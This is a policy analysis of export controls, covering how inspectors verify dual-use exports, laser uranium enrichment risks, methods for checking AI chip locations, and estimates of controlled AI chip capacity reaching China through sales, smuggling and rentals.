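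Suppliers could try to preserve the delay by tightening their controls as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled every year, they would have to cut the computing power available to the target state by two-thirds each year to keep a particular capability out of reach. In the 1990s, however, they were under pressure to loosen controls on supercomputers by raising the threshold as ordinary computers improved. Both pressures now apply to AI chips. The European Union sharply lowered its threshold for data-centre chips in 2026, but ordinary chips will reach a lower threshold sooner.

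The computing power needed to train some models is already too small to control. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth as many calculations as training GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

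## How does difficulty of inspection change the result?

An export licence usually restricts who may use an item, where, and for what. Suppliers can enforce those conditions only if they can find out when a buyer breaks them. Otherwise, they must either refuse honest buyers along with dishonest ones or sell anyway and accept that some items will reach weapons programmes. Officials can inspect a large machine on a factory floor fairly easily, but they have almost no way to follow a digital file. AI chips fall between the two, because suppliers can count them and probably locate them but struggle to tell what they are computing.

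### What an exporting state has to see

Suppose a government licenses the sale of a precision milling machine to a foreign pump manufacturer. Officials need to confirm that the exporter shipped the machine it described, that the manufacturer is not a front company, that it uses the machine to make pumps, and that it has not passed the machine on. Companies can lie about any of these. Toshiba Machine truthfully told the Japanese government which city its machines were going to, but lied about the model and the purpose.

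The table ranks four kinds of export, roughly from the easiest to monitor to the hardest.

| Export | What an inspector can check | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Its serial number, where it stands and whether it works | What the owner makes with it between visits |
| Materials | Weight and composition | How much an ordinary factory really used up |
| Know-how | Who received training or documents | What those people remember and whom they tell |
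| Digital files | Who first received them | Later copies |

Nuclear material is easier to track than its place in the table suggests. Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the quantity of each isotope stays the same except inside a reactor. If an enrichment plant takes in uranium containing 70 kilograms of uranium-235, and inspectors find 45 kilograms in the product and 20 in the waste, 5 kilograms are missing. Measurements are never exact and inspectors usually check only a sample, so the method gives them statistical confidence rather than proof. Chemical precursors such as thiodiglycol are harder to track. Making ink uses up thiodiglycol, so an inspector has to rely partly on the factory's own account of how much went into the ink.

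Suppliers can sometimes sell equipment without the know-how behind it. American and French enrichment plants run Urenco centrifuges under a "black box" arrangement that keeps the operators from learning the design. This would not have stopped A.Q. Khan, who was not a customer and took plans rather than machines.

Know-how takes time to learn, and some of it is lost in transfer, as Pakistan found with Urenco's incomplete drawings. A software file, however, can be copied exactly, and its owner may not notice. Acton notes that some computer codes for modelling reactors may also help with nuclear weapon studies.

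### Inspections that governments will tolerate

An inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see secrets. In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how serious this problem is for arms control agreements. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers build it, how users deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it between the two uses. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and civilian industries use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector is likely to learn about things the agreement does not cover.

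Vaynman and Volpe tested the argument on 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements are easiest here. | 16 cases, including warships and tanks. Agreements avoid inspections or limit them tightly. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements may need intrusive inspections, but governments can tolerate them. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements exist. |

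Perhaps their best comparison is between two attempts to limit missiles. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, when missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites and the Americans wanted extensive inspections. By the 1970s, many missiles stood in silos, and each side could recognise the other's from satellite photographs. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979.

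Meanwhile, the same two governments were making little progress on banning anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

A nuclear plant's purpose is as ambiguous as a spacecraft's, but inspecting the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear industry secrets, but they mentioned no wider military risk, and West Germany accepted the inspections.

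The 1979 comparison is fairly persuasive because the governments were the same and only the technology differed. The overall count is weaker evidence because only five cases fall in the worst group, and Vaynman and Volpe did their own rating of the technologies. They also count the one agreement in that group, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support for their theory because it has serious verification problems. The theory is harder to refute if both a missing agreement and a defective one fit it.

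### From treaties to licences

Vaynman and Volpe left out production equipment and components such as microprocessors, which largely make up export control lists. They expected most of the technologies they left out to be widely used and to have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, so their theory implies that suppliers will have trouble monitoring much of what they license.

Licensing officers also see an item earlier than arms inspectors do, when its military use is harder to identify. An engine listed on a licence application could go into a missile or a satellite launcher, whereas a missile already in a silo looks military.

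In other respects a supplier has an advantage over treaty negotiators. A treaty needs the rival's consent, but a supplier can make inspections a condition of sale, which gives a buyer who wants the item a reason to agree. The inspector will often visit a company in a third country, where fewer military secrets are at stake. A supplier can also refuse to sell when inspection is impossible, whereas negotiators may get no treaty. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting where monitoring will be difficult than whether an export control will delay acquisition.

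### A uranium plant smaller than a basketball court

Kemp considered secret centrifuge plants enormously difficult to detect. Laser enrichment plants could be even harder to detect. In SILEX, the leading process, a precisely tuned laser affects uranium-235 slightly more than uranium-238, which allows other equipment to separate them. On 30 November 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build a $1.76 billion plant in Kentucky, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). It would be the first commercial plant to use the process.

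Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, modelled how a similar process could produce weapon-grade uranium. His later slides, *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium* (Snyder 2021), describe a hypothetical 300-square-metre plant that makes 32.5 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 27.8 kilograms of such uranium as enough for a bomb.

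NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* notes that a laser plant like Snyder's would be smaller than a basketball court, while commercial centrifuge plants often cover tens of thousands of square metres. The comparison exaggerates the difference. Snyder's plant would do 9,000 units of enrichment work a year, while Urenco can do about 19 million. A centrifuge plant built for one bomb a year would also be far smaller than a commercial one.

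Electricity use probably matters even less at this scale. Snyder estimates that his design would need under 10 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, compared with 50 for Urenco. At 9,000 units a year, the average draw would be about 10 kilowatts instead of 51. Either could easily go unnoticed on an industrial estate.

The bigger change is probably in what a government would have to buy. CSIS's *SILEX* explains that centrifuge builders need special steel and carbon-fibre rotors, which suppliers control tightly, whereas laser plants rely more on lasers and precision optics with many civilian uses. Orders for lasers and optics would attract less suspicion. Both processes need uranium hexafluoride, so inspectors can still look for it.

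A secret laser plant would still be hard to build. NTI expects the need for powerful lasers and specialised expertise to remain an obstacle for many states, and Snyder thinks collecting the enriched uranium and reaching higher levels of enrichment may be difficult. The United States abandoned its laser enrichment programme in 1999 after spending 27 years and more than $2 billion on it. But that programme had to compete with other sources of reactor fuel, and a government that wants a bomb can accept a much higher cost.

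Little is publicly known about the risk. Snyder did not have access to the real design, and Science & Global Security's *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016) called for a formal public assessment by people who did. When American regulators licensed an earlier laser plant in 2012, the applicant, GE Hitachi, was the only organisation that knew the process in detail and had assessed this risk. According to Acton, its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

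Inspectors have already missed laser enrichment in a country friendly to them. In 2000, scientists at a South Korean research institute used a different laser process to make 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, some of it reaching 77 percent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that South Korea refused inspectors' requests to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It let them in in March 2004 but did not allow them to take samples, and still said that the laser research involved no nuclear material. The inspectors learned of the experiments only in August 2004, when the government declared them under a new agreement that required fuller disclosure. The government said it had learned of them only that June.

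The scientists also used lasers to separate other metals, which gave the centre an innocent purpose. But their uranium contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, roughly a millionth of the amount the IAEA associates with a bomb. The episode shows that scientists can hide laboratory experiments from inspectors. A plant large enough to supply a weapons programme would need much more uranium and equipment, so inspectors would have more to find.

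### More buyers than inspectors

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that BIS, the US export control agency, struggles to carry out its existing checks because it has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. BIS has the authority to compare licences with customs and shipping records, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

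The less often inspectors visit, the more a dishonest buyer can divert. Suppose a front company diverts 1,000 chips a year, and inspectors always detect the diversion when they visit. If they visit every buyer once a year, the company diverts about 1,000 chips before they catch it. If they can reach only one buyer in ten each year, chosen at random, the company goes undetected for ten years on average and diverts 10,000. Catching the company lets the supplier stop selling to it but does not recover the chips already diverted.

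Inspectors can improve on these odds by visiting buyers they suspect, but this makes their results hard to interpret. The share of visits that uncover a violation will tend to be higher than the share of all buyers who cheat, unless the cheats are good at deceiving inspectors.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the inspection work, though no such system exists yet. This would add capacity, but if exporters chose and paid the auditors, the auditors might be reluctant to report problems for fear of losing clients.

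### How to check on an AI chip

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that many proposals for governing AI focus on computing power because large training runs need physical sites and a lot of electricity, suppliers can withhold advanced chips, and officials can quantify computing power. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control in these ways. Ansari also points out that chip export controls rely on suppliers being able to verify the user and detect diversion after the sale, but give them no means of doing so.

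The sales network makes inspection harder. Some customers buy from a chip designer such as Nvidia, while others buy from server manufacturers or from many small resellers. Under American rules, the original seller is generally not responsible for a later resale unless it knew the reseller meant to divert the chips or deliberately ignored warning signs.

| Method | What a good result shows | Whom the supplier must trust | How it can fail |
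|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | The exporter had permission and the shipment matched it | The exporter, carrier and buyer | Someone forges papers or resells the chips later |
| Serial-number check | The number on the chip matches the records | Whoever keeps the records and labels the chips | Someone moves or copies a label |
| Data-centre visit | The chips were there on the day | The inspectors and the staff who guide them | Staff show dummy equipment or move the chips afterwards |
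| Live video check | The chips appeared to be there during the call | The camera, its connection and local staff | Staff stage the scene or fake the video |
| Return request | The owner could produce a chosen chip at short notice | The courier and the office that receives it | The owner sends a substitute |
| Location check | A working chip answered from within a certain distance | The chipmaker and the operators of the reference servers | Someone manipulates the network or a server |

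Avellar and Grunewald rate visits, return requests and location checks as highly effective, video as moderately effective, and document checks as the least effective. These ratings are their own judgements, not test results. They suggest using location checks continuously and saving visits for risky exports or suspicious results.

Data-centre visits can fail even when inspectors have the right serial numbers. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by confirming who their guides are and checking that the equipment works.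 A cryptographic test of a running chip would be a stronger check than reading its label.

Inspectors can test a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a data centre has secretly sold 10 percent of its chips, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it has sold 1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent, and inspectors need a sample of about 300 to reach 95 percent. Sampling therefore works well for detecting large sales from one site but poorly for detecting small sales spread across many.

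The inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what companies have shipped, not what each site holds now. Its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although data centres with a special authorisation called Validated End User status must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

Return requests would make the owner do more of the inspection work. BIS could pick a serial number at random and ask the owner to send that chip to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study), so a few requests would probably cause little disruption. However, BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, and embassies would need staff who could recognise a substitute.

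Avellar and Grunewald also point to Iraq, where the IAEA missed a secret weapons programme partly because its early inspections focused on particular facilities. Inspectors visiting declared data centres could similarly miss chips that never reached one.

### Location checks in law and industry

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in China. A slow reply is much less informative, because either distance or network congestion could cause the delay. The chip signs its answer with a built-in secret key so that another device cannot easily answer for it.

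Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, which is little compared with chipmakers' profits. But the method works only once the chips are running and connected to a network. It would miss any that disappeared from a warehouse, although a chip that never connected would be a reason to investigate.

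Researchers have built a basic tool for locating Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own tool, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes the software as opt-in. Honest customers may use it to manage their equipment, but smugglers have no reason to switch it on, so a voluntary tool mainly helps buyers who want to prove that they are complying.

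The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, would make the commerce secretary require location verification on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill calls for methods that are "feasible and appropriate" when it takes effect, without prescribing one technique.

### The right place but the wrong use

A chip can stay in its approved data centre while a forbidden customer uses it over the internet. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate this remote access, though the Bureau of Industry and Security could attach conditions to chip licences. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate such access where national security or foreign policy is at risk.

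Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. An auditor could use these records to estimate how much computing a customer has done, but the customer could hide the total by splitting the work between several companies. Auditors could also check whether a customer's stated purpose fits its ordinary business. A small biology laboratory that rented thousands of chips would look odd, but a well-chosen front company would not. Some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons research, may need too little computing power to stand out.

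Finding out what the chips are computing is harder still. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips could count calculations directly, but one estimate is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Even if chipmakers had started in 2026, suppliers would have to wait for them until the early 2030s.

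## How much controlled AI chip capacity still reaches China?

In early 2026, Chinese companies probably had access to export-controlled AI chips equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. Smugglers had brought somewhat under half of this capacity into China, and Chinese companies rented the rest from data centres abroad. These figures are rough. The smuggled amount alone could be less than half or more than twice its central estimate.

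Researchers measure AI chip capacity in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of the H100, a data-centre chip. Each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as more than one H100, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as much less than one. The measure leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, so it probably understates how useful the H20 is.

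### American rules since 2022

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS, its export control agency, wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed below the thresholds. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to less capable chips and replaced its test for the speed of links between chips with one for performance density. It also widened licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

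The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exemption for 18 allies and partners, and caps on how much BIS would readily approve for many other countries. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

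In April 2025, the United States required licences for direct sales of the H20 to China, and in July it lifted the restrictions. China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026, the United States made licensed sales of the H200 possible but continued to bar sales of Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20.

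### What changes when one country acts alone

None of these rules came from a multilateral regime. The European Union and South Korea have added advanced chips to their own control lists, but the chips Chinese companies most want are American designs. American licensing also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has few comparable foreign sellers, so the United States needs less help from other supplier countries than it did with machine tools.

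Acting alone also makes it easy to change course, as the H20 decisions showed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that Washington reopened H200 sales in the same month that interest in restricting remote access was growing in Congress, and concludes that together these sent mixed signals about US goals.

The United States still depends on other governments to catch smugglers, and those governments have promised much less than members of an export control regime would. Selling the controlled chips is legal in China. When Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, it charged them with fraud, presumably because breaking an American licensing rule is not a crime there. The case appears in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American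 Security, a Washington think tank.

Under its latest rule, Washington could also use measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A few days before BIS published the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

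### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS published an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect three days later, before the public comment period ended. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

The rule sets its threshold in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual figures. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

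A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre gives, or will give, more than this amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, and it counts computing power provided through an intermediary.

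A data centre in Malaysia that rents 600 H100s to a Chinese company would fall below the threshold for needing permission from BIS. If the customer later wanted 800, the operator would need permission, even if the chips had arrived legally years earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, count as one, so two linked sites with 500 chips each would exceed the threshold. Ten separate sites with 700 chips each might stay below it, and their 7,000 chips could run many copies of a model, but they would be much less useful than one large cluster for training a new one.

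Suppliers and data centres do most of the checking. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knew it needed a licence. Exporters therefore no longer benefit from not asking, though a customer can still lie about its owners.

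The rule separately requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the user is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The commerce secretary can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Data centres may also serve any amount of computing power to Chinese customers for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos people see, if BIS receives certain information about the service. Inspectors would struggle to detect whether the same chips were training a language model, which they could do. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this.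 The United Arab Emirates keeps favourable terms, including a presumption of approval for most licences, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

Lawyers also dispute what the law was before November. BIS says its October 2023 rules already barred suppliers from sending chips to third countries to serve Chinese customers remotely. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) questions this, because those rules did not mention computing services and BIS had not enforced them that way. In May 2025, BIS had warned only that training AI for Chinese companies was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. If BIS's reading prevails, companies could face penalties for rentals they thought were legal.

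Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS issued guidance on 1 December confirming a deadline of 17 February 2027. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not published its criteria, so it could approve most of them or almost none. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the following day, considers a middle path more likely than either robust enforcement or a purely transactional approach to China.

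### Chips sold legally

About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly the slower H800 and H20, according to estimates cited in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The best figure for the H20, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025, equal to about 220,000 H100s. These chips did not need a licence at the time, so they added to China's capacity without violating the controls.

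H200 sales could be much larger. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate that the January 2026 rule would permit sales equivalent to as many as 900,000 H200s. Counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent, that is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Deliveries may fall short of that ceiling, however. The American government charges 25 percent on the sales and reportedly limits each customer to 75,000 chips, so at least twelve customers would have to buy their full allowance to reach it. China may also continue to discourage imports to protect its own chipmakers. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described the effect on legal shipments as uncertain.

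### Three estimates of smuggling

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model has two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy directly from server makers and send part of each order to China. CNAS took order sizes and the number of front companies from press investigations where it could and guessed the rest.

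As a rough check, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. Some sellers may have invented their stock or advertised the same chips as others, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated the same total in two ways. The first method added up public allegations of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then lowered this figure to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. The methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, and combining them gave 660,000.

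The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents as Epoch AI compares them, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

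The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate into 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its count of sellers. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it thinks smugglers have moved to newer, faster chips.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators miss. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI considered rates across this range and chose about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, which is weak evidence for the most important number in the model.

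Two cases, Megaspeed and the Super Micro prosecution, also account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion, and no court has ruled on most of the allegations. The Super Micro case concerns servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment claims that smugglers diverted most of them, but it specifies only $510 million worth that reached China.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. As with Russia's imports, the exporters had more reason to hide the trade than the importers. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100s. This estimate covers only one route, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's total but cannot confirm it.

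### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's biggest buyers of American chips, according to a CNN investigation summarised in The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole?*. By late 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000 unexplained.

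Press reports allege that Megaspeed illegally shipped chips to China. In December 2025, the company said there was "no evidence" of such exports, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. In November 2026, it promised to cooperate with American investigators and said it had hired a US law firm to carry out a census of its chips.

Singapore says it is investigating. Its home affairs ministry said on 12 November that it had seized a former Megaspeed executive's passport in 2025 while investigating other offences, including purchases of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned the same day over an affair with this executive, whom American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of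 working for China. The US attorney general said the Justice Department had not yet concluded whether she was a spy. China has denied the allegation, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets. According to ChinaTalk, President Trump then successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, which made it less certain that the Commerce Department would enforce the new rule.

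The locations of the 50,000 chips in the scandal remain unclear. Some could be in storage, in transit or at sites missing from Nvidia's catalogue. Any that are in Malaysia and rented to Chinese customers count as remote access rather than smuggling. A chip location check could resolve much of this uncertainty for chips that are switched on.

### What a smuggled chip costs

Black-market prices give some idea of the cost the controls impose. CNAS cites an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. The manufacturer's price in other H100 cases on Epoch AI's list is about $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI gives both the black-market price and the manufacturer's price for two further orders.

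| Reported order | Manufacturer's price | Black-market price | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $50 million | $103 million | 106% |
| 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | 28% |

Epoch AI thinks black-market prices may typically be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A company that expects a leading AI model to earn far more than the chips cost will probably still pay. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This suggests China had no severe general shortage at the time, although companies training the largest models might still have struggled to find enough chips in one place.

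The mark-ups make smuggling lucrative. CNAS estimates that smugglers earned about $140 million in three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. Smugglers often use simple methods, such as labelling a shipment as tea or toys. Large orders can attract attention, but the broker in the $120 million sale apparently completed it even though its size triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff.

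### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips that they cannot legally buy. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They could also have rented in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the US. The White House has said that another developer, Moonshot, trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

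Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much capacity Chinese customers rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower limit is the total of the rentals that journalists had reported. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that leading American AI developers use left about 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduced this to 9 million.

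The upper limit is the capacity available to rent, but other customers were certainly using much of it. King thinks the figure is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. However, journalists probably missed some contracts, and some of the reported capacity was still under construction. ChinaTalk's analysts used a simulation to estimate about 1 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of Chinese companies' available computing power that comes from remote access fell from more than a third in April 2026 to roughly a fifth in November, when it used a new estimation model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total in April at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In November, ChinaTalk also estimated that the rented clusters suitable for training the most advanced models alone amounted to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If these made up at most a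 fifth of the total, the total must have been at least 6 million. New chips could explain some of the increase since April, but the change of estimation model probably explains a lot of it, so the fall in the share does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests, because they tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the capacity Chinese developers can use for their most advanced models. It also cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers must have rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

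### Adding up the channels

The table combines the channels in H100-equivalents and leaves out chips made in China. It uses a single smuggling estimate because the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI figures largely cover the same chips.

| Channel | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales | 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | None given |
| Smuggling | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
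| Remote access | To May 2026 | 670,000–1 million | Up to 9 million available to rent |
| All three | | 1.6–1.9 million | |
| Smuggling and remote access only | | 1.3–1.7 million | |

The total may still count Megaspeed's unexplained chips twice, since they could appear both in Epoch AI's smuggling figure and in reports of rented capacity. These chips equal about 111,000 H100s, and removing them entirely would lower the total by no more than 7 percent. The table also omits H800s and other slower chips that China bought legally before the H20, as well as any H200s delivered in 2026, so it understates the total foreign computing power Chinese companies had.

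Smuggled and rented chips together came to about 7 or 8 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. That is a small share for an economy of China's size, but at least six times what Chinese companies had obtained from legal H20 sales. The United States can cut off rented chips more easily than smuggled ones. A data centre in Malaysia can end a rental contract within weeks, and has a reason to if it needs more chips from Nvidia, while a smuggled chip will keep working in China for years whatever BIS does next.

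## Have the chip controls delayed Chinese chipmaking and AI models?

Chinese companies make far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and their chips are weaker, trailing American ones by years. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory explain much of this gap, and will probably hold Chinese chipmakers back until at least 2030. The controls' effect on AI models is much harder to see. Leading Chinese developers also train on rented and smuggled American chips, and their best models seem to be only months behind American ones.

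### A machine with one seller

A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer details, and smaller transistors let a chip do more calculations with the same area and power. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and chipmakers use them for processes of 5 nanometres and below, according to Al Bayan's *هواوي تتجاوز القيود الأمريكية بتقنية جديدة للرقائق*. (Names such as "5 nanometres" are labels for generations of technology and no longer describe any real dimension.)

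Few items are as easy to control as EUV machines. Goodman and colleagues thought suppliers could keep track of supercomputers when manufacturers sold them directly, in small numbers, and had to install and maintain them. EUV machines meet all these conditions, and a buyer that ASML refuses has no other supplier.

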